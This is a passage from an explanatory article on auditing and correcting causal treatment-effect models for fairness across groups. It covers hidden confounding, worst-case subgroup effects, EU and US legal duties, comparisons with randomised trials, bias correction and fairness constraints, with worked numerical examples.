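| After neither procedure | 29.6% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 28.9% |
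| Only after stenting, so surgery helps | 24.5% | 16.8% | 15.4% | 22.7% |
| Only after surgery, so stenting helps | 26.5% | 28.1% | 26.0% | 27.2% |
| After either procedure | 34.0% | 32.7% | 26.6% | 35.3% |

Among patients whom surgery would help, women were 7.7 percentage points less likely than men to have it (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 11.2), and Black patients were about 7 points less likely than others. Black patients and women also had surgery less often among those who would avoid a heart attack whichever procedure they had. The largest racial gap, 8.7 points, was among patients who would have a heart attack whichever procedure they had.

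Social circumstances could have been a hidden confounder, so Zhang and colleagues ran the analysis with and without each patient's insurance and a measure of neighbourhood deprivation. The results were almost identical. Among patients whom surgery would help, for example, the gap between women and men was 7.6 points instead of 7.7. The researchers suggest that the many medical features in the records already reflected these circumstances. The comparison tested only two social measures and can't rule out other hidden confounders.

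Two results give reason to doubt the estimates. In all four columns, the patients whom surgery would help were the least likely to have it. Doctors may have chosen poorly, or they may have relied on information that the model lacked, such as which arteries were blocked. The patients who would have a heart attack after either procedure were also the largest of the four types, so they made up at least a quarter of the total, which is surprisingly high for the year after treatment. The records may have counted the heart attack that led to the procedure as a new one, in which case the four types wouldn't describe how patients respond to treatment.

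Race was missing for about half of the patients in the hospital database, and the study left out anyone whose race or sex was unknown. Zhang and colleagues say that the results are not a judgement on doctors' behaviour, because doctors choosing a procedure can't know how the patient would fare under each one.

An audit like this mainly gives someone planning an effect model a reason to ask how people made the decisions. Unequal treatment doesn't distort the CATE if the recorded features explain the difference and overlap holds. Hidden confounding can make the CATE wrong even when treatment rates are equal, as in the earlier example.

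### Audits that allow for hidden confounders

*Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to audit past treatment without assuming that the records contain every confounder. It uses data from before the treatment existed, when every recorded outcome was Y(0), the outcome without treatment. If people with the same features face the same untreated risk before and after the treatment became available, the older records show how many people in the later period would die without treatment, and the later records show how many received it.

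The audit compares groups by the share of people who received treatment among those who would die without it. Suppose 90 of 100 patients would die untreated, and doctors treated 50 of the 100. At most 10 of the treated patients would have survived anyway, so between 40 and 50 of the 90 received treatment. The share is therefore between 44% and 56%, whatever unrecorded information the doctors used.

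When fewer people would die, recorded features can make the range much narrower:

| | Patients | Would die untreated | Treated | Treated among those who would die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 50 | 45 | 10 | 5 to 10 |
| Others | 50 | 5 | 40 | 0 to 5 |
| Total, using frailty | 100 | 50 | 50 | 5 to 15 |
| Total, ignoring frailty | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 to 50 |

The analyst can use frailty to conclude that between 10% and 30% of those who would die received treatment. Without it, any figure from 0% to 100% is possible.

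Byun and colleagues applied the method to Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for Covid-19, using a US national database of over seven million confirmed Covid-19 patients. They studied patients who were eligible for the drug and not in hospital. When they set no limit on hidden confounding, the ranges were uninformative. Very few of these patients would have died without the drug, and more received it than would have died. The data were therefore consistent with either all or none of the patients at risk of death having received it.

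To narrow the ranges, the researchers limited how strongly hidden factors could influence treatment. They compared people with the same recorded features and assumed that the chance of treatment for those who would survive without the drug, divided by the chance for those who would die, lies between 1/γ and γ. A γ of 1 means no hidden confounding. If p(x) is the untreated risk of death and π(x) the share of people treated, the limits are:

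$$\frac{\pi(x)}{p(x) + \gamma\{1 - p(x)\}} \;\le\; P(A = 1 \mid \text{would die},\, X = x) \;\le\; \frac{\pi(x)}{p(x) + \{1 - p(x)\}/\gamma}$$

For example, if 20% of similar patients received the drug and 2% would die without it, a γ of 1.11 gives a range of about 18% to 22%.

Among patients who would have died without Paxlovid, Black patients were less likely to receive it than White patients for any γ up to 1.11, and less likely than Asian patients for any γ up to 1.21. Above those values, the ranges overlapped. For comparison, the effect of diabetes, a recorded risk factor, on a patient's predicted chance of receiving the drug corresponded to a γ of 1.09. The researchers concluded that only a hidden factor more influential than diabetes could explain the gaps.

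This limit is fairly low, since the margin between 1.09 and 1.11 is small and some factors probably matter more than diabetes. For example, patients have to start Paxlovid within five days of their first symptoms, so people who seek care late can't get it, and they may also be at higher risk. However, to close the gap, a hidden factor only slightly stronger than the limit would have to make the Black patients most at risk more likely to get the drug than their records suggest, and the White patients most at risk less likely.

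The results also depend on people with the same features having the same risk of death in both periods. New variants and vaccination can change that risk during a pandemic. The method is more convincing for a stable condition, or for a programme that starts in one region while a similar region goes without it.

### How far an average can mislead

A dataset can pass the earlier checks and still support a conclusion that holds only on average. Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, propose a measure of how badly the average effect could mislead for some part of the population. The analyst chooses a minimum share α of the people in the study. The worst-case subpopulation effect is the lowest average effect in any subpopulation of at least that size:

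$$\text{WTE}_\alpha = \min_{Q\,:\,\text{share} \ge \alpha} E_Q[\tau(X)] = E[\,\tau(X) \mid \tau(X) \le q_\alpha\,]$$

Here q_α is the value that separates the lowest share α of CATEs from the rest. To find the worst case, the analyst ranks people by CATE and averages the CATEs in that lowest share. The formula applies when a larger effect is better. If the treatment is meant to reduce something, such as deaths, the analyst averages the highest CATEs instead.

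Suppose a course raises the chance of finding work by 12 percentage points for 60% of applicants and by 4 points for 30%, and lowers it by 6 points for the remaining 10%. The average effect is 7.8 points. For the worst-affected 40%, the average is (0.3 × 4 − 0.1 × 6)/0.4 = 1.5 points. Any group that makes up at least 40% of applicants, such as women or people over 50, must gain at least 1.5 points on average. A group that makes up 10% could lose as much as 6 points on average. Any group larger than 25% must benefit on average, because the lowest possible average effect for a group of exactly 25% is zero.

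The analyst doesn't have to name the groups in advance, so the measure also covers combinations such as older women with little schooling. Jeong and Namkoong suggest basing α on the size of the groups that matter, and choosing a smaller value if the study underrepresents them. Smaller values need more data because, for a tenth of the population, only about a tenth of the records are directly relevant.

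In one test, researchers used American survey data from 2009 to estimate whether enrolment in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, made people more likely to have seen a doctor in the previous two weeks. People in poor health are more likely to enrol and to see doctors anyway, so the researchers adjusted for 396 features, including medical history and earnings. The average effect was positive and statistically significant, but it was no longer significant for the worst-affected 80% of people.

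The average effect also lost statistical significance in later years. Groups that gained more from Medicaid, such as recent immigrants, had become a smaller share of the population, while highly educated people, who gained less, had become a larger share. So an analyst in 2009 could have known the result might not last. But the loss of significance doesn't prove that the effect disappeared, since estimates for part of the population are less precise.

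By contrast, data from a randomised survey experiment passed the check easily. Respondents were more likely to object to public spending on "welfare" than on "assistance to the poor", and the difference was significant even among the 20% of people the wording affected least.

A poor worst-case effect is a reason to check who is at the bottom of the ranking, but it doesn't mean that a particular social group is at a disadvantage, because the people at the bottom may have little in common besides their low CATEs. A good result can also be misleading if hidden confounding distorts the CATEs, or if the model will be used for kinds of people the study didn't include.

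### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act does not yet require these checks, but Article 10 will require some of them for "high-risk" systems. Developers will have to use data that are sufficiently representative of the people the system will serve, and as complete and free of errors as possible. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, an online edition of the amended text, they will also have to state what the data are supposed to measure, examine them for biases that could lead to discrimination, and identify gaps. They will have to pay special attention to systems whose outputs influence their future data. For example, an office that trains nobody from a group gets no new evidence about that group.

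Lawmakers postponed these duties, which were due to start in August 2026. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. That list includes employment and education, the National Law Review reports, so it could cover a model that assigns people to job training. For AI in products such as medical devices, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028.

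Checking for bias often requires data on race or health, but European privacy law restricts the use of such data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lets developers and users of AI systems process this data to detect and correct bias, but only if no other data would work. They must protect the data, not share it with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. This permission already applies, so developers can start checking before the duties take effect.

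Article 10 sets no numerical standards and doesn't mention overlap or effective sample size. A developer might think group counts are enough to show that the data are representative, even if hardly any members of one group received the treatment.

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". eCFR's *Part 92—Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) defines these as any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions, which would include an effect model that helps doctors choose a treatment. Health-care providers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use variables measuring protected characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination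 from each tool, according to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile (2024). They have had to comply since May 2025.

A federal court struck down parts of the rule in October 2025, but the rest remains in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). Its duties concerning decision tools were still in the official code in July 2026.

An American hospital that used the diabetes model described earlier would have to identify and reduce the risks, because the model uses age and sex. A model that used postcodes but no protected characteristics might not trigger this duty, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply. The rule doesn't require hospitals to examine training data, which they may not have if they bought the model from a company.

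Enforcement may weaken as well. The US health department, HHS, has announced a rule to remove provisions based on discriminatory effects from its regulations under Title VI, a related civil-rights law. HHS argues that the law bans only intentional discrimination. Most of the flaws these checks can find put groups at a disadvantage without anyone intending it.

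## How can a trained model be tested and corrected group by group?

A model can be wrong for one group even if its training records pass every check. Analysts usually test a prediction model on held-out data, which are records set aside before training. This works less well for an effect model, because held-out records contain no true effects to compare with the predictions. These records also share the training data's hidden confounding because they come from the same source.

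In the earlier example of caseworkers who preferred to train unmotivated people, the job rates in group B's files were 44% with the course and 46% without it, although the course adds 10 percentage points for everyone. If the office sets aside a random half of these files, the rates in that half will be about the same, and the model's wrong prediction of −2 points will match the difference between them almost exactly.

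### What held-out records can test

Held-out records can reveal errors that arose during training, such as when regularisation pulled a small group's predictions towards the majority's. For each held-out person, the analyst computes a doubly robust pseudo-outcome, which the DR-learner uses as a noisy stand-in for the individual effect. The average pseudo-outcome in a group estimates its group average treatment effect (GATE), and the analyst can compare this estimate with the model's average prediction for the group. The estimate is reliable if overlap holds, there is no hidden confounding, and either the propensity model or the outcome models are accurate.

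A group's average prediction can be correct even when the predictions for people within it are wrong, as with the shrunken predictions of 9.5 points for people who would gain 20 and 4.5 for people who would gain nothing. To find the error, the analyst has to average the pseudo-outcomes separately for people with different predictions. The averages would be close to 20 for those predicted to gain 9.5 and close to 0 for those predicted to gain 4.5, which would show that the predictions are too close together.

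Pseudo-outcomes can also show which of two models is more accurate for a group. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative Error-Based Evaluation Framework of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators*, recommend estimating the difference between the two models' squared errors, called the relative error:

$$\delta = E[\,\hat\tau_1(X)^2 - \hat\tau_2(X)^2 - 2\{\hat\tau_1(X) - \hat\tau_2(X)\}\,\tau(X)\,]$$

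Relative error is the difference between two models' mean squared errors. The square of the unknown CATE appears in both errors and cancels out, so mistakes in estimating the CATE matter less. Suppose one model predicts an effect of 10 points for everyone in group B, another predicts 4, and the group's average effect is 6. The relative error is 10² − 4² − 2 × (10 − 4) × 6 = 12, so the second model is better, however much the true effects vary within the group.

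A confidence interval for one model's error is valid only if the propensity model and both outcome models are fairly accurate. An interval for the relative error between two models requires only that the product of the propensity and outcome errors be small. Guo and colleagues train the propensity and outcome models so that this interval stays valid even if the outcome models are wrong, as long as the propensity model is right. This could help with small groups, where only a few treated members can be used to predict how the rest would fare with treatment.

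The method still assumes no hidden confounding. In the example with the biased caseworkers, it would rank a model that predicts −2 points for group B above one that predicts the correct 10.

In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, Young and Dillon (2026) compared tests on observational data with the results of an experiment. Microsoft had switched on a new Windows feature for randomly selected devices, while other users could turn it on themselves. Young and Dillon measured the feature's effect on the outcome it was designed to change and on a general measure of performance.

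For each dataset, the researchers calculated how much better CATE models predicted held-out pseudo-outcomes than a single average effect did. They concluded from both datasets that the effect varied between devices for the targeted outcome but not for the general one. The observational estimates also ranked types of device in the right order but exaggerated the size of the effect. In the experiment, the feature lowered the probability of the targeted outcome by 43 percentage points on average, compared with an observational estimate of 54.

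| Type of device | Reduction, experiment | Reduction, observational data | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most affected by the feature | 46 points | 56 points | 10 points |
| Least affected by the feature | 23 points | 41 points | 19 points |

The error was nearly twice as large for the least affected devices. If these were groups of people, the model would rank them correctly but exaggerate one group's benefit much more than the other's, which matters when a threshold decides who gets treatment. The same records gave the right average effect for the general outcome, so they probably lacked a confounder that mattered only for the targeted outcome. Without the experiment, an analyst would have had no direct way to discover this.

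### Comparing estimates with a randomised trial

A randomised trial has no hidden confounding, so analysts can use one to check estimates from observational data. Comparing only the average effects can miss errors that cancel out across groups. *Detecting critical treatment effect bias in small subgroups* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that looks for errors in any subgroup but ignores those too small to matter.

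The analyst chooses a set of features V, such as age and sex, and a tolerance δ. The null hypothesis is that the two sources differ by no more than δ for every combination of those features:

$$H_0:\ \big|\,E[\tau_{\text{trial}}(X) - \tau_{\text{obs}}(X) \mid V]\,\big| \le \delta \quad \text{for every value of } V$$

The test has four steps.

1. For each trial participant, the analyst computes a simple stand-in for the effect. In a trial that treats half the participants, this is twice the outcome for a treated person and minus twice the outcome for an untreated one. These values average out to the true effect.
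2. The analyst subtracts the observational estimate for that person, after moving it up or down by at most δ. If the hypothesis is true, some set of moves makes the remainders average zero in every subgroup.
3. The analyst splits the participants into two halves, multiplies each person's remainder by that of each person in the other half, and gives more weight to pairs with similar features. If the estimates are wrong for some kind of person, similar people tend to have remainders with the same sign, and the products add up to a large positive number.
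4. A neural network searches for the moves that bring this total, after scaling for chance variation, as close to zero as possible. If even the best moves leave it larger than chance would explain, the analyst rejects the hypothesis.

The adjustments also show which groups have biased estimates. For example, if the network had to raise the estimates for older women by almost the full tolerance, the observational data probably understate the treatment effect for them.

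The analyst measures the bias by repeating the test with different tolerances. The smallest tolerance that the test does not reject is a lower bound on the largest bias in any subgroup. With the usual 5% significance level and enough data, the bound holds about 95% of the time.

The analyst then compares the lower bound on the bias with a critical value, the amount of bias that would change the conclusion. Suppose observational data suggest that a course helps women over 50 by 12 points. A bias of 12 points could explain the whole effect, so the analyst should discard the conclusion if the lower bound is 15. If the lower bound is 5, the test gives no reason to discard the conclusion.

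The researchers tried this on data from a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, treating part of the data as an observational study and adding biases to it. When they added a bias of $60 to one subgroup, the lower bound stayed close to $60 even when the subgroup made up about 14% of the data. A test that compared averages detected much less of the bias as the subgroup shrank. The new test also worked when 12 subgroups had biases that roughly cancelled out. It became unreliable when the researchers replaced the neural network with a linear function, which was too simple to describe those biases.

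They also applied the test to the Women's Health Initiative, an American project that studied hormone therapy after menopause in a randomised trial and an observational study. In 2002, the trial's average result suggested that the therapy raised the risk of coronary heart disease, and prescriptions fell around the world. But most of the heart disease had occurred in older women, and earlier observational studies had suggested that younger women benefited. The researchers asked whether bias in the observational study could account for the estimated benefit for women aged 60 or under who were within ten years of menopause.

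De Bartolomeis and colleagues kept the conclusion that the therapy helped these women, because overturning it would have required a bias of 0.32 and the lower bound was 0.25. This conclusion agrees with current medical guidelines. A comparison of averages gave a lower bound of only 0.11, while tests with no tolerance rejected the observational study altogether.

This support is limited. Heart disease was rare among younger women, so the figures are hard to interpret as changes in risk and are mainly useful in comparison with each other. Since 0.25 is only a lower bound, the true bias could still exceed 0.32.

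The test also can't check estimates for people outside the trial's range. The hormone trial enrolled women aged 50 to 79 who had not had a hysterectomy. The observational estimates could be badly wrong for a woman of 45, and this comparison would not reveal it. Analysts often use observational data because trials left some groups out, and the test can't check the estimates for those groups. Even within the trial's range, the comparison assumes that people with the same features would benefit equally in both studies. If that is false, a difference between the studies may not be due to bias.

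### Testing a group's average prediction

When an auditor cares about a few named groups, a simpler test is available. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* provides a test for group bias as defined earlier:

$$\hat B_g = \text{average predicted effect in group } g - \text{trial GATE in group } g$$

The analyst estimates the standard error of this gap by repeatedly resampling the data. If the gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, the model has a statistically significant group bias. An analyst who tests many groups should set a stricter limit, because some gaps will look significant by chance.

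Small groups make this test weak. Suppose that a trial includes 100 treated and 100 untreated members of a group, and that about half of them have the outcome. The standard error of the GATE is then 7.1 percentage points, so the margin of error is about 14 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point bias, the trial needs this many people in each arm:

$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.25 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.10^2} \approx 390$$

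| Group members in each arm | Margin of error | Chance of detecting a 10-point bias |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 points | 17% |
| 100 | 14 points | 29% |
| 390 | 7 points | 80% |
| 1,570 | 3.5 points | over 99% |

If the group makes up a tenth of the participants, the whole trial needs about 7,800 people. Testing whether the model's bias differs between two groups takes about twice as many people from each, because both estimates are uncertain. Adjusting for features that predict the outcome can reduce these numbers. If the features explain 30% of the outcome's variation, about 275 people per arm are enough instead of 390.

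A finding of "no significant bias" is weak evidence that a small group is unaffected. With 100 people per arm, a measured gap of zero is consistent with a bias of up to 14 points in either direction, so an auditor should report that range. The lower bound from the subgroup test has the same weakness, because a bias that affects only people who are scarce in the trial barely raises it. The estimates can therefore appear most reliable for the groups with the least evidence.

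### Why a model's group averages can be wrong

*Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* argues that even a correctly specified model, meaning one capable of representing the true effects, can have group bias. This needs qualification. If the model's features include group membership, averaging the true CATEs within a group gives exactly the GATE:

$$E[\tau(X) \mid G = g] = E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid G = g]$$

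A model that predicted every conditional average treatment effect perfectly would have no group bias, so any group bias must come from fitting the model to limited data, for instance through regularisation. The study attributes this bias to estimation when it measures effects as differences.

The paper's opening simulation is weak evidence for the broader claim. The researchers built different errors for each group into the main example, so the group averages had to be wrong. Standard learners trained on the same 250 simulated people also had group biases, but errors are expected with so few people.

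Accurate predictions can give a wrong group average in two other ways. One occurs when the features omit group membership. As an earlier example showed, a model can then predict the correct CATE for the features it has and still be wrong for both groups, however much data it learns from.

The other problem is that averaging the ratios a model predicts for the people in a group can give the wrong ratio for the group. Suppose an advertisement raises the chance of a purchase from 1% to 3% for half of a group and from 10% to 11% for the other half. The ratios are 3 and 1.1, which average 2.05. But the group's overall purchase rate rises from 5.5% to 7%, a ratio of 1.27. To get the right figure, the analyst must weight each person's ratio by their chance of buying without the advertisement.

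### Correcting a group's average

The obvious correction is to subtract the measured gap from every prediction in the group. In a small group, however, the measured gap may be mostly noise. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* therefore subtracts only part of it:

$$\text{corrected prediction} = \hat\tau(x) - \gamma_g \hat B_g, \qquad \gamma_g = \frac{b_g^2}{b_g^2 + \sigma_g^2}$$

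Here b_g is the group's true bias and σ_g is the standard error of its measured bias. Suppose the model overestimates the effect by 3 points in each of two groups, one with 100 people per trial arm and the other with 5,000.

| | 100 per arm | 5,000 per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the measured gap | 7.1 points | 1.0 point |
| Share of the gap to subtract (γ) | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Typical error in the group's average, no correction | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
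| Same, after subtracting the whole gap | 7.1 points | 1.0 point |
| Same, after subtracting the share γ | 2.8 points | 0.9 points |

Subtracting the whole gap more than doubles the small group's typical error while reducing the large group's by two thirds. The partial correction avoids this harm but hardly helps the small group, which needs more trial data. In practice, the analyst has to estimate γ because the true bias is unknown, so the results will be somewhat worse than in the table. The analyst also needs fresh trial data to check the correction, because a correction will look better than it is on the data used to choose it.

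The researchers tested the method at Booking.com, a travel website that had offered a free benefit to a random half of eligible visitors to encourage hotel bookings. The experiment covered 18.5 million visits with the offer and as many without it. An existing model had predicted how much the offer would multiply each visitor's chance of booking, and the researchers grouped visitors by country of origin.

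The model's average predictions varied much less between countries than the measured effects did. Its errors ranged from about −2 to more than +4 standard deviations of the measured country effects for the countries with the least data, but stayed within one standard deviation for the five largest countries, which supplied over 75% of the data.

Subtracting the whole gap almost eliminated the error for the largest country. It also reduced the largest overestimate but made the largest underestimate worse by nearly one standard deviation. The partial correction brought the predictions closest to the measured effects overall. Some of the original error may reflect real changes in behaviour, since the model had learned from an experiment a year earlier and the new experiment ran from January to March 2020, when Covid-19 began to disrupt travel.

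Better group averages don't necessarily lead to better decisions. The researchers also used data on 14 million advertising impressions from Criteo, an advertising company, and divided customers into five groups by how likely they were to buy without seeing an ad. They then calculated how much profit a firm would make by advertising only to people whose predicted response justified the cost. Subtracting the whole gap reduced profit the most. One of the two formulas for partial correction also caused a significant loss, but correcting only statistically significant gaps did not.

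One likely reason is that the correction shifts every prediction in a group by the same amount. This can improve the group's average while making predictions worse near the threshold, where a small change can alter who is treated. A uniform shift also can't change the order of people within a group or spread out predictions that are too close together. In the example with predictions of 9.5 and 4.5 points, group B's average is already right, so the correction would leave its predictions unchanged.

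### Finding errors in groups nobody named

Multi-accuracy is a way to correct errors within groups and in combinations of features that nobody thought to check. Kern, Kim and Zhou (2024), in *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts*, apply it to effect models. An outcome model μ̂ is multi-accurate if its errors have almost no relationship with any function c in a chosen set C:

$$\big|E[\{Y - \hat\mu(X)\}\,c(X)]\big| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in } C$$

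For example, c could equal 1 for women over 50 with little schooling and 0 for everyone else. The requirement then limits the average error for those women. It is weaker than calibration within groups, because it doesn't limit the average error at each level of the prediction.

The method corrects a T-learner as follows.

1. The analyst trains separate outcome models for treated and untreated people and sets some records aside.
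2. For the treated people in the set-aside records, the analyst subtracts the predicted outcomes from the actual ones.
3. A simple auditing model, such as a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, looks for features that predict these errors. If it finds a pattern larger than α, the method adjusts the outcome model to reduce the errors and searches again.
4. The analyst does the same for untreated people. The difference between the two corrected models is the new predicted effect.

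In the example with compressed predictions, the auditing model could detect that trained members of group B with outdated skills find work more often than predicted. The correction would then raise the predictions only for those people. But the auditing model has to capture the combined effect of skills and group membership, which a linear regression does only if the analyst includes their combination as a feature.

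The same α allows larger errors in smaller groups. If c marks a group's members, the left side of the requirement equals the group's share of the data times its average error. With α at 1 percentage point, the average error can be at most 2 points for a group that makes up half the data, but as much as 20 points for one that makes up 5%. The errors of the treated and untreated models can also add up in the predicted effect. To protect a small group, an analyst therefore has to set a much smaller α and have enough records from the group to meet it.

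Multi-accuracy can also protect against changes in the population. Ordinary reweighting requires the analyst to know what the new population will look like. Kern and colleagues prove that a multi-accurate model satisfies the following limit in a new population Q, even if the analyst didn't know about Q in advance:

$$\big|E_Q[\{\tilde\tau(X) - (Y(1) - Y(0))\}\,c(X)]\big| \le 2\alpha$$

This works because a change in the population amounts to giving some kinds of people more weight, and the audit has already checked many sets of weights, though a simple auditing model covers only simple changes. Suppose older members of group B rise from 1% of the population to 20%. The limit holds if the audit covered a function that gives each of them 20 times as much weight, together with the groups of interest.

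The proof also assumes no hidden confounding and that the training data include treated and untreated people of every kind found in the new population. If the set-aside records contain the same hidden confounding as the training data, the auditing model will not detect the resulting bias. The researchers therefore propose a second version, which trains the outcome models on a large observational dataset and corrects them using a small randomised trial.

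In simulations with moderate or large changes in the population, the correction consistently made the T-learner more accurate. When training data were scarce, the corrected T-learner also outperformed a causal forest in the simpler simulations. The benefit for the DR-learner shrank as the training data grew. Combining a confounded observational dataset with a small trial also reduced errors. A causal forest trained only on the trial did well only when the people it was applied to resembled the trial's participants.

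The researchers then used data from the Women's Health Initiative to predict hormone therapy's effect on blood pressure from age and ethnicity. Correcting the observational models with trial data made their estimates of the average effect more accurate, even with only a small part of the trial data. The corrected models also predicted the CATE better than the uncorrected ones. The true CATE was unknown, so the researchers estimated it from other trial participants, and errors in that estimate could affect the comparison. They reported only overall accuracy, so the results don't show whether the correction improved predictions for any particular ethnic or age group.

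### When there is no trial

Without a trial, an analyst can calculate how much hidden confounding it would take to change a conclusion, as the earlier audit of Paxlovid treatment did. This is called sensitivity analysis. The marginal sensitivity model, which De Bartolomeis and colleagues describe as one way to set the tolerance in their test, limits how strongly a hidden factor U can influence who gets treatment:

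$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{P(A = 1 \mid X, U)\,/\,P(A = 0 \mid X, U)}{P(A = 1 \mid X)\,/\,P(A = 0 \mid X)} \;\le\; \Gamma$$

The numerator is a person's odds of treatment given the recorded features and the hidden factor, and the denominator is the odds given the recorded features alone. A Γ of 1 again means no hidden confounding. If half the people with the same recorded features receive treatment, a Γ of 1.5 means the hidden factor can put a person's chance of treatment anywhere between 40% and 60%.

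In the example with the biased caseworkers, half of group B took the course and 44% of them found work. With a Γ of 1.5, the share of people who would find work with the course can be at most 1.5 times as high among the untrained as among the trained, and at least two thirds as high. The same limits apply to the share who would not find work with it. Between 29% and 63% of the untrained would therefore have found work with the course, so the average of Y(1) for all of group B lies between 37% and 53%. The same calculation puts the average of Y(0) between 38% and 55%, so the average effect lies between −18 and +15 percentage points.

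| Γ for group B | A person's chance of training | Possible average effect in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −2 points |
| 1.2 | 45% to 55% | −10 to +6 points |
| 1.5 | 40% to 60% | −18 to +15 points |
| 4 | 20% to 80% | −39 to +36 points |

The right Γ can differ between groups. It is 1 for group A, where a lottery decided who was trained, and 4 for group B, where the caseworkers trained 20% of motivated people and 80% of the others. Using a Γ of 1.2 for both groups would make the estimate for A look less certain than it is, and the range of estimates for B would exclude the true effect.

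The analyst can also look for the smallest Γ at which the difference between the groups could disappear. Here it is about 1.3, because the range for group B then reaches 10 points. A hidden factor would only have to move a person's chance of training from 50% to as low as 43% or as high as 57%. Anyone who knew how the caseworkers chose people would find this plausible, so the office shouldn't conclude that the course harms group B. These ranges leave out sampling error, which would widen them for a small group.

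Analysts can judge which value of Γ is realistic by comparing the hidden factor with a recorded feature, as the Paxlovid audit did with diabetes. If a trial covers some of the same people, analysts can also use the test by De Bartolomeis and colleagues to check whether the trial's effects fall within the range for a given Γ. If the effects fall outside it, that Γ is probably too small, provided that people with the same features would benefit equally in both studies.

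The Windows study shows how a sensitivity analysis can give false reassurance. Young and Dillon used a different measure, the share of the unexplained variation in both treatment and outcome that a hidden factor would have to explain to reduce the estimated effect to zero. For the targeted outcome, that share was about 75%, so the estimate looked very secure, but it was 11 points too large. For the general outcome, the share was only 1.3%, although the estimate was accurate. The feature's true effect on the targeted outcome was so large that even a serious bias could not have hidden it, while its effect on the general outcome was very small.

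Their comparison with recorded features was also misleading. A hidden factor as influential as the strongest recorded predictor of the general outcome would have changed the estimate for the targeted outcome by only about one point. Young and Dillon recommend testing estimates against values other than zero, such as the cost of treatment. When comparing groups, useful values are the threshold for treatment and the other group's predicted effect, because a much smaller bias may move a group across either one.

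## Do fairness constraints on treatment rules help the groups they are meant to protect?

The corrections described so far aim to make predicted effects more accurate. Developers can also require a model's predictions or decisions to meet a fairness criterion, whether or not this improves accuracy. They can apply such a fairness constraint to the estimated effects, the features or the treatment rule.

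A constraint can close a gap between groups by improving one group's results or by worsening the other's. Many evaluations report only the remaining gap and the overall average outcome, so readers can't tell which happened.

### Constraining the effect estimates

Kim and Zubizarreta (2023), in *Fair and Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Policy Learning*, limit how much the average predicted effect may differ between two groups.

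1. The analyst computes doubly robust pseudo-outcomes, as for a DR-learner.
2. The analyst chooses a set of functions b(X) of the features, such as age, age squared and age times years of schooling. The predicted effect will be a weighted sum of these functions.
3. An optimisation program finds the weights β that bring the predictions as close as possible to the pseudo-outcomes while respecting the limit δ:

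$$\min_{\beta}\; E[\{\hat\varphi - \beta^\top b(X)\}^2] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \big|E[\beta^\top b(X) \mid G = a] - E[\beta^\top b(X) \mid G = b]\big| \le \delta$$

4. The rule treats everyone whose predicted effect is above zero.

Equal average predictions don't guarantee equal treatment rates, as Kim and Zubizarreta acknowledge. Suppose the model predicts a gain of 6 points for everyone in group A. In group B, it predicts a gain of 20 points for half the members and a loss of 8 for the rest. Both averages are 6, but the rule treats all of group A and only half of group B.

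They tested the method on two simulated groups of equal size. A person's true effect was x³/2, where the feature x averaged 1 in the first group and −1 in the second. The treatment therefore helped people with a positive x and harmed people with a negative one. In a sample of 100 people, Kim and Zubizarreta report, the best rule treated less than 5% of the second group. (Their formula implies about 16% in a large population.)

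Setting δ to zero forced the model to predict the same average effect for both groups, although the true averages were 2 and −2. The resulting rule treated more of the second group and fewer of the first. The average outcome fell by 0.13, about an eighth of what the best rule gains over treating nobody. Looser limits on the gap between the predicted averages lowered the outcome much less, and the first reductions in the gap had almost no effect on it.

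In this simulation, the loss that Kim and Zubizarreta call the "price of fairness" benefits neither group. The best rule already treats everyone who would gain from treatment. The constraint worsens the second group's results by treating additional people whom the treatment harms, and anyone it stops treating in the first group would have gained.

The study also used records of 2,013 white and 3,175 Black American defendants to build a rule for pretrial release that minimises rearrests. The constraint reduced the racial gap in the rule's decisions from 0.32 to 0.09 and raised the estimated rearrest rate from 27% to 34%. That is about a quarter more rearrests, though Kim and Zubizarreta call the effect on risk small. Besides race, the model used only age, sex and number of earlier arrests. Judges know much more about defendants, so hidden confounding could distort these figures.

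*Eliminating unintended bias in personalized policies using bias-eliminating adapted trees (BEAT)* (Ascarza and Israeli, 2022) applies a similar idea to marketing by changing how a causal forest scores its splits. A split scores higher if it separates people with different treatment effects, and lower if its two sides differ in their protected attributes. The forest then learns only differences in effect that are largely unrelated to those attributes. If women respond more strongly to a discount than men, a firm using BEAT gives up that information to distribute discounts more evenly.

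### Adjusting the features

Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, adjust the features used in the search for the best rule but leave the search itself unchanged. They wanted rules that caseworkers could read, so they used policy trees, which assign people to programmes through a few yes-or-no questions.

1. The analyst estimates how each person would fare in each programme, using all recorded features, including protected attributes.
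2. The analyst replaces each feature in the rule with the person's rank within their own group. A woman who earned more than 30% of women gets the same value as a man who earned more than 30% of men.
3. A program searches for the tree that gives the best average estimated outcome when its questions refer to these ranks.
4. The analyst converts the cutoffs back into ordinary units for each group. The 30th percentile of earnings might be 20,000 francs for foreign women and 40,000 for Swiss men.

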